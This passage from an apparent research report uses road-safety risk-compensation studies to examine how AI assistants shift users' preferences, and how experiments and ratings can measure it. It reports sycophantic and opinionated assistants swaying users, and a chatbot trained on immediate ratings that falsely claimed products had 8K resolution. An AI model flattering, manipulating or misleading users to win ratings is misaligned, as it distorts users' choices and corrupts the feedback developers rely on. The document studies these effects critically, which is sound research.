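Risk-taking remains a possible explanation for the rise in fatal run-off-road crashes. For cars, the rise was 34% on wet, snowy or icy roads and only 4% on dry ones, and the 4% could be chance. Drivers who trusted their brakes too much on slippery roads would produce this pattern, but so would drivers who misused the brakes or steered too hard, because anti-lock brakes activate most on slippery roads. Kahane and Dang say they still have no convincing explanation.

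Some crashes that look like compensation can happen without any change in how drivers behave. In *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, Evans compared seven General Motors models that got anti-lock brakes as standard between the 1991 and 1992 model years. On wet roads, the later cars were 32% less likely to run into the vehicle in front but 30% more likely to be hit from behind, probably because they stopped too quickly for the drivers following them. The only evidence that drivers with anti-lock brakes followed more closely is an earlier result from the same research, a 23% rise in dry-road crashes into a moving vehicle ahead. Its standard error is 15 percentage points, so it may well be noise.

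The British evidence also counts against risk-taking as the main explanation. For *A survey of the effectiveness of ABS in reducing accidents*, Broughton and Baughan (2000) received replies from about 21,000 car owners, who reported 1,684 accidents. After allowing for mileage, age and other differences, they estimated that anti-lock brakes went with 3% fewer accidents (range: 12% fewer to 7% more). Men up to 55 had 16% fewer accidents, while older men had 10% more and women 18% more, though neither increase was quite statistically significant. If overconfidence were the main problem, it should show among the younger men, but they gained the most. Broughton and Baughan suggest that younger men may press the pedal harder or respond better when it shudders. Drivers who knew more about anti-lock brakes also had fewer accidents in cars that had them. This link is only suggestive, because just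 26% of the owners contacted replied, and people who take an interest in their brakes may be better drivers in other ways.

I would be wrong, then, to treat Munich as the typical case.

The taxi drivers are the best evidence that people adapt when they can feel a change in their brakes, but most motorists seem to have changed their driving much less. Some of the expected benefit also failed to appear for reasons unrelated to risk-taking.

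### Driver assistance and attention

Driver assistance can reduce people's attention as well as their safety margin. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows the car to keep a chosen gap behind slower traffic. In a simulator experiment that Vrolix describes, people drove faster with it and followed the vehicle ahead more closely. In another, drivers using it ran into a stationary queue more often than drivers without it. Such systems did not detect stationary objects at the time. The drivers had been told about the limits but apparently still expected the car to cope.

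A test-track study measured the loss of attention more directly. Its 18 drivers had to press the brake pedal whenever the brake lights of the car in front came on. With adaptive cruise control, they responded within a safe time about a third less often, and the effect was strongest among people who scored high on sensation seeking. Lane-keeping also got worse, although the drivers still did all the steering.

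Partial automation steers and controls speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that car insurers fund, worked with MIT to study drivers who used one such system, Volvo's Pilot Assist, for a month. Drivers were more likely to look at a phone, eat or do something else with their eyes and hands when the system was on than when they drove unaided. Some did so more as they got used to the system, and others did so from the start.

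The institute's trial of Tesla's Autopilot is more revealing because it recorded how drivers responded to being monitored. Autopilot monitors drivers' attention largely by sensing force on the steering wheel. It displays a reminder if it senses none for a while, and the warnings become stronger if the driver does not respond. Fourteen drivers set off 3,858 warnings over four weeks. Initial reminders rose by 26% between the first week and the fourth, while escalations to a stronger warning fell by 64%.

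These drivers let the first reminder come more often, but responded before it could escalate. They had learned that a nudge of the wheel, which takes very little attention, is enough for the sensor. If they had learned to pay attention, they would have set off fewer reminders of both kinds. An engineer who looked only at the escalations would have concluded that the drivers were becoming more careful. Fourteen people in one model of car cannot show how common this is, but the two trends are hard to explain in any other way.

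The design of a driver assistance system seems to affect how willing drivers are to step in. Some systems switch off when the driver turns the wheel, while others let the driver and the car steer together. In an IIHS survey, owners of cars with shared steering were more likely to say they would step in when the road situation required it. The survey didn't measure what they actually did, and people who like to stay involved in driving may choose such cars.

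Research published by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, partly conflicts with the IIHS results. Consistent with those results, drivers who owned cars with these systems were more often distracted when the systems were on. But drivers who had borrowed such cars for a few weeks were less often distracted when the systems were on. Perhaps people watch an unfamiliar system closely and relax once they trust it. If so, a short trial can suggest that a system reduces distraction when its long-run effect is to increase it. The two groups were different kinds of drivers in different cars, however, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of experience.

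### Hedlund's conditions

In a 2000 lecture reviewing the research, Hedlund proposed four conditions that may explain why Munich's taxi drivers adapted when most people wearing seat belts did not. As Vrolix sets them out, adaptation is more likely when people notice the change, it affects them, they have a motive to act differently, and they are free to do so.

Beams hidden inside car doors fail the first condition, while seat belts pass it but hardly affect the task of driving. Anti-lock brakes affect driving much more for people who make real use of them, and taxi drivers presumably also have a motive, since faster trips leave time for more fares. The conditions are only a guide, however. Drivers cannot feel an airbag working on an ordinary journey, yet Vrolix describes American insurance data in which injury claims for models that had just gained airbags rose relative to other cars in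 two of the four periods studied. The other two periods showed no effect.

An assistant that gives personal advice meets the conditions to different degrees:

- **Noticing.** Users read every reply, so they can hardly miss the tone. They may still not realise that a new release has changed it, much as many drivers did not know which brakes they had.
- **Being affected.** A validating reply to someone who has just quarrelled with a friend can change how that person feels and what they do next. A validating reply to a request for a spreadsheet formula probably changes very little.
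- **Motive.** Agreement is pleasant and saves the effort of thinking again. Someone whose business plan has to survive a meeting with a bank has a reason to want criticism instead.
- **Freedom.** Users can ask for whatever they like and rate it however they like. Paid annotators work to a developer's guidelines, which leaves them less room to change how they rate.

On this reasoning, a developer should expect more adaptation in ratings from ordinary users than from annotators, and more in personal advice than in routine office work. But the first condition, that people notice the change, may not apply to tastes. Hedlund's rule of thumb that people will not compensate for a safety measure they do not notice makes sense for a driver deciding how fast to go. But someone could come to prefer agreeable replies without noticing that the replies had become more agreeable, so a change that users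 overlook could still have a response slope above zero.

### Where the comparison stops

Brakes are not retrained on how people drive. The Munich taxis had the same brakes throughout the study, so the researchers could watch drivers adjust to a fixed system. If a manufacturer had taken the shorter following distances as a sign of what drivers wanted and retuned the brakes, the drivers would have had to adjust again. Developers create this cycle when they retrain an assistant on its users' ratings. An f taken from road safety therefore describes, at best, how users respond to a single release.

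These studies also measure what drivers do, so they don't show that preferences changed. A taxi driver who follows more closely with better brakes may still want a quick trip at a tolerable risk, and have found that he can now make the trip faster. The Autopilot drivers may have wanted to look at their phones all along. To estimate a response slope, researchers have to vary what an assistant gives people and then find out what those people want.

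## Measuring how much an assistant changes its users

To estimate a response slope experimentally, researchers first record what people want before they use the assistant. They then randomly assign how much of the behaviour each person will get, with a comparison group that gets a different amount or none. Weeks or months later they ask everyone again, and they ask once more after the exposure has stopped to see whether the change has lasted. Most experiments on AI assistants skip this last step.

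Suppose the developers in the running example recruit 200 people who have never used the assistant and who want 30% of its replies to validate them. A random half get a version that validates them in 20% of replies, and the other half get one that does so in 60%. After a few months, the 20% group prefers 40% on average and the 60% group prefers 60%:

response slope = (60 − 40) / (60 − 20) = 0.5

Letting people pick their own version would invalidate the estimate. If those who had always wanted 60% took the 60% version, and those who had always wanted 20% took the 20% version, the same formula would give a slope of 1, even though the assistant had changed nobody. Comparing groups also removes the effect of changes the assistant didn't cause. If a fashion made everybody want 10 points more validation, the groups would end at 50% and 70%, and the slope would still be 0.5.

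People's answers can drift even when nothing happens between surveys. In an experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy overall. Before they had seen any AI's answers, they leaned slightly towards one answer in the first block of trials (52.2%) and lost the lean in later blocks (49.2%). If there had been fewer of these baseline trials, the researchers could have mistaken some of the early drift for an effect of the AI. Once people saw an AI's answers, they changed their own in 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed with them and 0.3% of those where it agreed.

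The gap between the exposures matters as much as the number of people. If individual preferences have a standard deviation of 20 points, two groups of 100 give a 95% range for the slope of about 0.36 to 0.64. If the developers had tried versions only 10 points apart, the range would be about −0.05 to 1.05, and they would need 16 times as many people to get the same precision. A cautious developer who tests only small changes may therefore learn almost nothing about the slope.

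### Five minutes with a chatbot or a stranger

Shi and colleagues ran two experiments in which people recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then assigned each person to one or the other at random, regardless of preference. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and the human listeners and the AI had the same instructions to be supportive and empathetic. After a five-minute text chat, people said which they would choose next time. Among the 944 people in the analysis, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

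After five minutes of conversation, people who had talked to an AI were 25 points more likely to choose an AI than people who had talked to a human. Most of this gap seems to come from people who expected to prefer an AI and changed their minds after talking to a person. Of those who got a human, 62.2% had asked for an AI beforehand, and that share fell by about 17 points. Of those who got the AI, 67.7% had asked for one, and that share rose by only about 2 points. These changes are approximate because the two questions differed slightly, with the later one asking about a future experience and a "human stranger". The experiments show that a short conversation can change people's choices a lot, but not that talking to the AI caused most of the change.

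The assignment was not perfectly random either. Anyone the software could not match with a human within three minutes got the AI instead. In one experiment, a technical error also sent a batch of 50 people to the AI, which the researchers corrected by recruiting more people and discarding some at random. The human was also a modest comparison, since an anonymous stranger wrote about 15 words per message, against the AI's 57, and a friend who already knew the story might have done better.

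### Four weeks of daily conversations

Because people answered straight after the chat, their answers may reflect a passing mood. Shi and colleagues therefore ran a 28-day study with OpenAI, in which participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. At the start and end of the study, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could name both an AI and a human.

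| Conversations | Would choose AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% (+11.6) | 82.6% → 72.3% (−10.3) |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% (+9.5) | 80.5% → 75.1% (−5.4) |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% (−1.2) | 83.1% → 81.6% (−1.5) |

The effect of personal rather than non-personal conversations is the difference between the two changes, 11.6 − (−1.2) = 12.8 percentage points. For choosing a human, the same subtraction gives a fall of 8.8 points. Using ChatGPT every day apparently had little effect by itself, since people who used it for non-personal topics hardly changed.

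The main weakness is attrition. The analysis covers 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, or 39%. Some withdrew, and the researchers excluded others for missing surveys, skipping daily tasks or sending too few messages. People who hate confiding in a chatbot are likely to skip the daily task, so those left in the personal group may be the most open to persuasion. If the missing people were spread evenly across the groups and would not have changed, the effect across everyone who enrolled would be about 5 points instead of 12.8.

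The starting figures are a further reason for caution. Before the conversations began, 31.6% of the personal group would have chosen an AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. Random assignment of some 330 people to each group would rarely produce a gap that wide, and selective dropout may partly explain it. Shi and colleagues adjusted for each person's initial preference and still found three times the odds of choosing AI in the personal group (range 2.1 to 4.4 times). But this adjustment can't correct for differences between the groups in how readily people change their preferences.

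Calculating a response slope from these results requires a measure of exposure, and it isn't obvious which to use. Emotional support accounted for 43% of conversations in the personal group, about 10% in the open-ended group and almost none in the non-personal group. If that share is the exposure, the personal group moved 0.3 points for each point of exposure, while the open-ended group moved 1.1. Either a little emotional support produces most of the effect, or the share of such conversations is the wrong measure. Participants whose feelings the AI validated more often were also more likely to choose AI at the end, but validation wasn't randomised, and people who were already warming to the AI may have shared more feelings for it to validate.

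### Varying the assistant's manner

The experiment closest to the running example varied how much the assistant agreed with people. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant, for three weeks. The three assistants were the same model with different instructions. People with an assistant had four conversations a week about personal matters, and the researchers chose topics where agreement might do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

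Each week participants rated how inclined they were to seek advice from their assistant and from friends and family. People still favoured friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral one, a difference of 0.19 standard deviations (d). If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average member of the sycophantic group would be at about the 58th percentile of the neutral group in relative preference for the assistant. The difference appeared early and persisted through the three weeks.

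The weekly question doesn't quite measure changed preferences, because it asked people about the assistant they had been using, so the two groups were rating different products. One group may have given higher ratings because its assistant better suited the preferences people already had, rather than because using it changed those preferences. The survey at the start asked about AI chatbots in general, so it doesn't provide a matching baseline. To find out whether three weeks of agreement increases people's taste for agreement, researchers would have to offer both groups the same choice at the end.

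Ibrahim and colleagues included such a choice in a separate study, the blind test in which 54.6% picked the sycophantic assistant. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Because participants had exchanged only three messages with each assistant, the study measures what they wanted at that moment, not how exposure had changed it. Giving the same test to the participants in the three-week study would have produced a response slope.

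The effect on satisfaction with other people is easier to interpret, because everyone answered the same question about their own social life. The sycophantic group averaged 5.51 out of 7 and the neutral group 5.70 (d = 0.20). Time spent with others did not fall. Ibrahim and colleagues preregistered satisfaction as an exploratory outcome, so the result needs replication. Dropout was much lower than in the 28-day study, at 16% of those with an assistant and 10% of those without.

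### Why two groups may not be enough

A slope calculated from two groups assumes that the response follows a straight line between them. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with five versions of an assistant in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They identified a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user through humour, claims of feelings and signs of personal interest. They added or subtracted this direction in controlled steps to make the assistant warmer or colder. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one version each, and most of them talked to it every weekday for four weeks.

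People who had talked to the warmer versions were 5.8 points more inclined, on a 100-point scale, to seek AI companionship in future than people who had talked to the colder ones. But the response peaked at a moderate level of warmth, and the warmest version put people off.

A two-group experiment can be very misleading when the curve has this shape. Suppose the developers in the running example add a group that gets 100% validating replies, finds them cloying and ends up preferring 50%. The slope is 0.5 between 20% and 60% exposure, but −0.25 between 60% and 100%. A developer who tested only the 20% and 100% groups, which prefer 40% and 50%, would calculate a slope of (50 − 40) / 80, or 0.125, and conclude that validation hardly affects what people want. The error matters because Kirk and colleagues estimate that a typical model released in 2025 was somewhat warmer than their unmodified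 one, which places it on the rising part of the curve.

The answer also depended on what the researchers asked. In the first conversation, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones. Yet people's sadness at the end of conversations increased over the month, and faster with the warmer versions. So exposure made people enjoy warmth less but more inclined to come back for it. From the same users, a developer would get a negative slope using enjoyment ratings and a positive slope using intentions to return.

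If the full range from the coldest version to the warmest counts as 100 points of exposure, the warmer and colder versions were 75 points apart on average, so a difference of 5.8 points gives a slope of about 0.08. This estimate is crude, because a wish for AI companionship differs from a wish for a particular degree of warmth, and averaging hides the peak. Still, it suggests that the running example's 0.5 is high for a month's use. The effect over several years is unknown.

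Kirk and colleagues looked for a lasting effect, which few studies do. A separate group of 1,506 people talked to one of the versions once and answered the same questions a month later. The warmth of that single conversation had no detectable effect on whether they wanted AI companionship. This makes it doubtful that the large differences after a five-minute chat would last, although the experiments compared different things. None of these studies measured the effects of *repeated* exposure a month after it had stopped, which is what a developer most needs to know.

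### Assistants that suggest what to write

Writing assistants offer another test, because they can influence opinions without arguing for them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), people wrote about whether social media is good for society while an assistant suggested how to continue. The researchers had given the assistant a view on the question. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reports that more than 1,500 people took part, and that those with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write in agreement with it. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held its opinion, and most had not noticed that it was biased.

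The later survey matters because people may accept a suggestion just to finish sooner, so the essays alone could not show whether anyone had changed their mind. But the survey came soon after the writing, and when the experiment was published it was still not known how long the effect lasts.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how the influence works. They showed 19 people replays of their writing sessions, asked what they had been thinking at each point, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. The suggestions appeared after a pause of about two seconds, often before the writers had worked out what they wanted to say. Writers then switched from thinking up ideas to judging the suggested ones, and elaborated on those they agreed with. They felt fully in control because they could always edit the text.

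The logs partly support this. Writers who saw suggestions about a topic were more likely to cover it in their essays, even after accounting for text they had accepted directly. But the assistant based its suggestions on what people had already written, so some writers might have covered the topic anyway. Randomly assigning individual suggestions would settle this. The interviews are better evidence that people can fail to notice influence, which supports the earlier doubt about applying Hedlund's first condition to tastes and opinions.

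### Performative power

A regulator, or a developer worried about the worst case, may care less about the slope than about how far a platform could move its users if it tried. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of this:

P = the largest value, over all changes f that the platform could make, of the average over users of distance(z, z_f)

Here z is a user's current data, such as what they click or say they prefer, and z_f is what that data would be after the change f. Each possible change would move users' data by some average distance, and the performative power is the largest of these averages.

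In the running example, the assistant now validates 30% of the time and its users prefer 45%. If it never validated anyone, they would come to prefer 30%, a move of 15 points. If it always did, they would come to prefer 80%, a move of 35 points. If all users respond alike, performative power is the larger of these moves, 35 points.

Performative power can be high even when the response slope is zero. Suppose a release makes half the users want 20 points more validation and the other half 20 points less. The average preference hasn't changed, but the average user has moved by 20 points. An experiment that compares group averages would miss this, and nobody can observe the same person both with and without the release. The experiment's result is therefore a lower bound on performative power. The measured effect of any single change is also a lower bound, because the platform might have been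 able to make a different change with a larger effect.

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured such a bound for web search. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results, and over five months it recorded about 57,000 searches. Moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42%, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. The question had legal weight because the European Commission had fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results.

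Rearranging the search results changed what people clicked, so stable preferences alone don't determine clicks. This doesn't show that preferences changed, because people may want the same page as before but trust the order or not bother to read further down. The design also wouldn't suit a study of preference shift, because it chose a new arrangement for every search. That works for clicks, which respond at once, but tastes develop over weeks, so researchers studying them must give each person the same version throughout.

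Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that, under certain conditions, performative power limits how much a platform can gain by steering its users rather than learning what they are like. A platform with no such power can do no better than fit its users as they are. In the model that Hardt and colleagues study, personalisation increases power and competition reduces it, so that two firms with interchangeable services have none. The result about competition offers little reassurance about assistants, because the people in the model change their behaviour deliberately, to get a better result from the firm, and can take their business elsewhere. Even under fierce competition, two equally agreeable assistants could both increase their users' taste for agreement.

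### Learning, manipulation and conduct

A well-run experiment can show that an assistant changed what people say they want without showing whether they learned something or the assistant manipulated them. After five minutes with an AI, Shi and colleagues' participants rated its emotional support about one point higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected to. Those who had wanted a human ended up rating the AI as highly as those who had wanted an AI did at the start. People who wanted a human and got one rated the support 0.7 points lower than they had expected to. Perhaps participants had misjudged both kinds of support and learned from experience, as people do when they try a new restaurant. But they would give the same ratings if the AI had won them over with flattery.

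Other measurements can make one explanation more likely. If people come to want something because they have discovered how good it is, their enjoyment should hold up. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, enjoyment of the warmer versions fell as attachment rose, and a month with them brought no measurable improvement in mental health or social connection. These average results fit a habit better than a discovery, but participants varied a lot, with 45% coming to like and want their assistant more and only 23% wanting it more while liking it less. Researchers could also explain to participants how their assistant worked, then ask again what they want. A preference that disappears once people understand how they acquired it is more likely to have come from manipulation than one that survives. "Deciding which preferences should count" discusses whether a developer should act on the preferences that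 survive.

People may also not act on the preferences they state. Shi and colleagues did not observe whom people turned to when they were upset, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that people were less satisfied with others but spent no less time with them. Kirk and colleagues tried to measure behaviour by letting participants say goodbye to their assistant at the end, which took some time. After a month, 44% did so. They had reported much more sadness about conversations ending than those who left without saying goodbye, so the stated feeling was related to behaviour. But the warmer versions as a group did not get significantly more goodbyes than the colder ones, although they had clearly increased people's stated wish for AI companionship. One reason is that many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Of those people, 16% felt worse afterwards.

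Saying goodbye is a small act, and people may do it partly out of politeness. Researchers could test the effect more directly by letting people set the share of validating replies when the trial ends, and recording which setting they use over the following month. The settings would be in the same units as people's exposure, so the researchers could calculate the slope from behaviour and compare it with the slope from the survey. Users' ratings of deployed products can't replace such a trial, for reasons covered in "What training on user ratings teaches an assistant".

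## Reading feedback from people who adapt to being learned from

Suppose an assistant has 100 users, and 50 of them like its validating replies. Over the next few months, 20 of the users who dislike these replies leave. Approval among the remaining 80 is now 62.5%, up from 50%, although nobody has changed their mind.

Approval would also reach 62.5% if everyone stayed and a quarter of the critics began to approve because their wants, beliefs or tactics had changed. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether people left or which of these changed.

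Counting users is an easy first check. In the example, the number of people who approve is still 50, so the assistant has won nobody over. But new users can hide the loss. If 20 people join and half of them like validation, the assistant has 100 users again and 60% approve. Ratings also may not show what drives people away. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) found that long waits made people less likely to keep asking an AI questions, but did not noticeably affect their votes on its answers.

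Users can also stay but not rate. According to *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), people who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are mostly the very satisfied and the very dissatisfied, and a plain average of their ratings can be 40 to 50 percentage points off. The paper's correction estimates, for each topic, how likely people are to rate and how likely a rating is to be positive, then weights the topics by how common they are. In simulations, this cut the error from 25–43 points to 4–13. But the method needs prior information about how readily satisfied and dissatisfied people rate, and those habits may change as people adapt.

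More data of the same kind may not help. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study a user who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results, while an observer sees only the choices. Suppose an assistant's advice helps 40% of the time and a friend's helps 60%. A user who notices every success, but also mistakes half of the failures for successes, will think that the assistant helps 70% of the time (0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6) and the friend 80%. Biechy and colleagues prove that this user's choices look exactly like those of a user who judges every result correctly and whose assistant and friend really do help 70% and 80% of the time, provided both users start with the same expectations and choose in the same way. The observer therefore can't tell the two users apart by watching for longer.

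An observer who can intervene may do better. If the assistant deliberately fails many times in a row, a clear-sighted user gives up on it, while a user with confirmation bias explains the failures away and keeps coming back. The test does not work for every bias, because someone who overlooks some successes but recognises every failure reacts to the failures just as a clear-sighted user would. Deliberately giving bad advice to people with real problems would also be hard to justify.

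### Users who try to teach the system

People who know a system is learning from them may change their behaviour in response, much as the Autopilot drivers learned which nudge of the wheel would register on the sensor. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* tested this with a custom music player. The researchers recruited 750 people and analysed the behaviour of 657. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike or skip songs. The player always chose songs at random, so differences between the groups had to come from what people believed about it.

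The researchers told half the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and told the other half that the study was about what people in general like. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the rest no information. People told about likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those told about listening time. People who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more ratings than those who didn't, and skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds. They may partly have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted, but they also used the pause, back and scroll controls more, which the instructions had not mentioned.

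This shows that people give more or less feedback depending on how they think a system uses it. It doesn't show that the feedback misstated their tastes, because the researchers didn't measure taste separately. The evidence that people misstate their tastes comes from a survey afterwards about real platforms. One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to hear more punk. Others avoid liking songs they enjoy because they fear getting too many similar ones. About 47% of participants described such tactics, but this figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the answers and its results varied a lot.

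A system that takes the thumbs-up at face value will conclude that the listener likes the song. The same mistake can reverse the result of a trial comparing two versions of a product. A new version may collect more likes because people enjoy it less and are working harder to correct it. An assistant's users could mislead its developers in similar ways. Someone tired of praise might give a thumbs-up to every critical reply, including the bad ones, and training on those ratings would reward bad criticism. Or a user might ask for "brutal honesty" only to offset the flattery they expect. If the developers then made the assistant harsher, that user would get more criticism than they wanted.

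### When impulse and reflection disagree

People's behaviour can be a poor guide to what they want even when they aren't acting strategically. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a media platform to a host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may love crisps, or may hope that somebody will take the bowl away.

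In their model, a user has a reflective side and an impulsive side. After each item, such as a video, the reflective side still wants another with probability q. Each wanted item is worth v, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. Each item also has a probability p of triggering the impulse to continue, whatever the reflective side wants. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". On average:

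session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The user wants 1/(1 − q) items and gains v − W from each, then consumes another p/(1 − p) items on impulse and loses W on each. With v = 2 and W = 1, the model gives these results:

| Content | q | p | Items wanted | Items consumed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| More satisfying | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
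| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.80 | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| Too moreish | 0.80 | 0.85 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The more satisfying content and the more moreish content both produce sessions of nine items, so a platform that measures only session length can't tell which kind it is offering. If it keeps increasing moreishness, sessions lengthen to ten items, at which point the user gains nothing by visiting. If moreishness increases further, the user's reflective side decides not to visit at all. The platform would see engagement climb steadily until the user suddenly quit.

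The same could happen with an assistant if validating replies prolong a conversation that the user would rather have ended. The user's preferences never change in this model, so longer conversations after a release need not mean that anybody has come to want more validation. However, Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective side's preferences are the real ones, an assumption discussed in "Deciding which preferences should count".

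### What it takes to correct the system

A user who knows about the problem could try to teach the system by refusing what tempts them. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out when this is worth the effort. An algorithm that maximises engagement can offer either a tempting item that holds everyone's attention for longer or a better one that some users value more. One of Shirali's examples is a therapy chatbot whose affirming replies keep people talking but delay their progress.

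Suppose the better item is worth 10 to a user and the tempting one 8, and most other users really do prefer the tempting one. If our user accepts it, the algorithm will go on offering it, for a benefit of 8 every time. Refusing it brings nothing now, but shows the algorithm what kind of user this is, and from then on it offers the better item. The sacrifice pays only if the user looks far enough ahead:

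horizon needed > value of better item / (value of better item − value of tempting item)

This gives 10 / (10 − 8), or 5 interactions. If the tempting item were worth 9, the user would have to look more than 10 interactions ahead, because the gain from each later interaction would be smaller. This horizon is how far ahead the user has to care. They only have to refuse once, because in this version of the model people who prefer the tempting item never refuse it. A user with a shorter horizon takes the tempting item, and the algorithm goes on serving its own goal.

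A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, makes this easier. Suppose the click lowers the user's payoff by 1 and the tempting item holds attention twice as long as the better one. The user can then click and still accept the tempting item about half the time, which gives an expected benefit of 0.5 × 8 − 1 = 3 instead of 0. The horizon needed falls from 5 interactions to 3.5. If the click took no effort, the horizon would fall to 3, provided that people who like the tempting item still never clicked.

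The burden on an assistant's users is probably greater than these numbers. Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them, that the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves, and that it adapts to the individual within a session. When developers instead retrain one assistant on everyone's ratings, a single user's refusal hardly affects the next version. That user would bear the whole burden of teaching the assistant and get almost none of the benefit.

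### Following the same people and asking them questions

Developers can detect departures by following the same individuals over time. In the opening example, they would find that 50 people still like validation, 30 still dislike it and 20 have left. They would also see whose ratings changed among the people who stayed, but not whether the change came from tactics, beliefs or wants.

A panel of this kind needs a comparison group. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask a language model for advice every day for five days. Some used a version that remembered earlier conversations, some a version that drew on a survey about them, and some an unpersonalised version. Several changes over the five days came mainly from repeated use rather than personalisation. Without the unpersonalised version, the researchers could easily have attributed these changes to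 personalisation.

The main problems are expense and dropout. Ibrahim and colleagues paid a $10 bonus for completing all 12 sessions of their three-week study. For 1,000 people, that would come to $10,000 on top of their basic pay. Following people for years would cost far more, and those who agreed to it might not be typical users.

Asking people directly can separate changes in their beliefs, wants and tactics, which a panel mixes together. A developer could ask how often the assistant's praise is deserved, what share of replies people would like to be validating, and whether they ever rate a reply to influence later ones. The answers are informative only as far as people understand their own views and motives and are willing to report them. A survey of current users will also miss those who have left.

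Asking users questions can also reveal impulsive use. If the user of the more moreish content says they wanted five items and the logs show nine, there are four extra items, so p/(1 − p) = 4 and p is 0.8. Because surveys produce far less data than logs, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out when engagement is a good guide. If changes that lengthen sessions also raise reported satisfaction, the platform can rely more on its logs.

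### Waiting before asking for a judgement

People often rate advice before they know how it turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained one version of a shopping chatbot on ratings given right after the conversation, and another on ratings given once the outcome of the purchase was known. A language model simulated the customers during training. Then 200 people shopped with one version or the other, and rated it before and after learning whether their purchase met their requirements.

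| Version trained on | Rating before outcome (out of 5) | Rating after outcome | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The immediate ratings give no reason to prefer either version. Yet training on immediate ratings had taught chatbots to mislead customers. In one simulated conversation, a chatbot trained this way said that two products had 8K resolution when neither did.

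Waiting for real outcomes is slow, so Liang and colleagues used a language model to simulate them during training. The simulation can leave out what the chatbot told the customer, so that the chatbot isn't rewarded for raising false hopes. This works well for shopping, where the outcome depends on facts such as whether a television has 8K resolution, but it is much less clear how to simulate whether validating someone after a quarrel was good advice.

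In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected people's delayed judgements of their everyday chatbot conversations. Their browser extension asked people to rate a conversation and, when it detected a later email on the same subject, asked them to rate the conversation again. Over two weeks, eight people had 182 relevant conversations and rated 71 of them twice, on average 44 hours apart. Trust ratings changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of those. One participant had relied on ChatGPT when confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that the policy no longer applied.

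This is weak evidence of a general fall in trust. Eight people supplied all the ratings, mostly about homework, and trust was the only one of five measures with a statistically significant change (p = 0.045). Being asked repeatedly may also have made people more critical, as one participant reported. The study is more useful as a guide to the practical difficulties of collecting repeated ratings. Participants received between $40 and $100 each, the extension had to read their email, and most conversations never got a second rating.

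Delayed judgements work best for detecting false beliefs, because people have had time to find out the facts. They work much less well for detecting preference shift, because the assistant has also had more time to change the person. Someone who rates a validating reply more highly after six months may have found that it was good advice, or may have come to like validation more.

### Modelling why people give feedback

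A developer can also build an assumption about users' motives into the learning system. This addresses tactics but does not detect departures, and a wrong assumption can do harm. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot that watches someone walk along a pavement and must work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. If the person is trying to teach the robot, staying on the pavement suggests that walking on the grass is not allowed, since a teacher would have walked on it to show that it was. If the person is just going somewhere, staying on the pavement is much weaker evidence.

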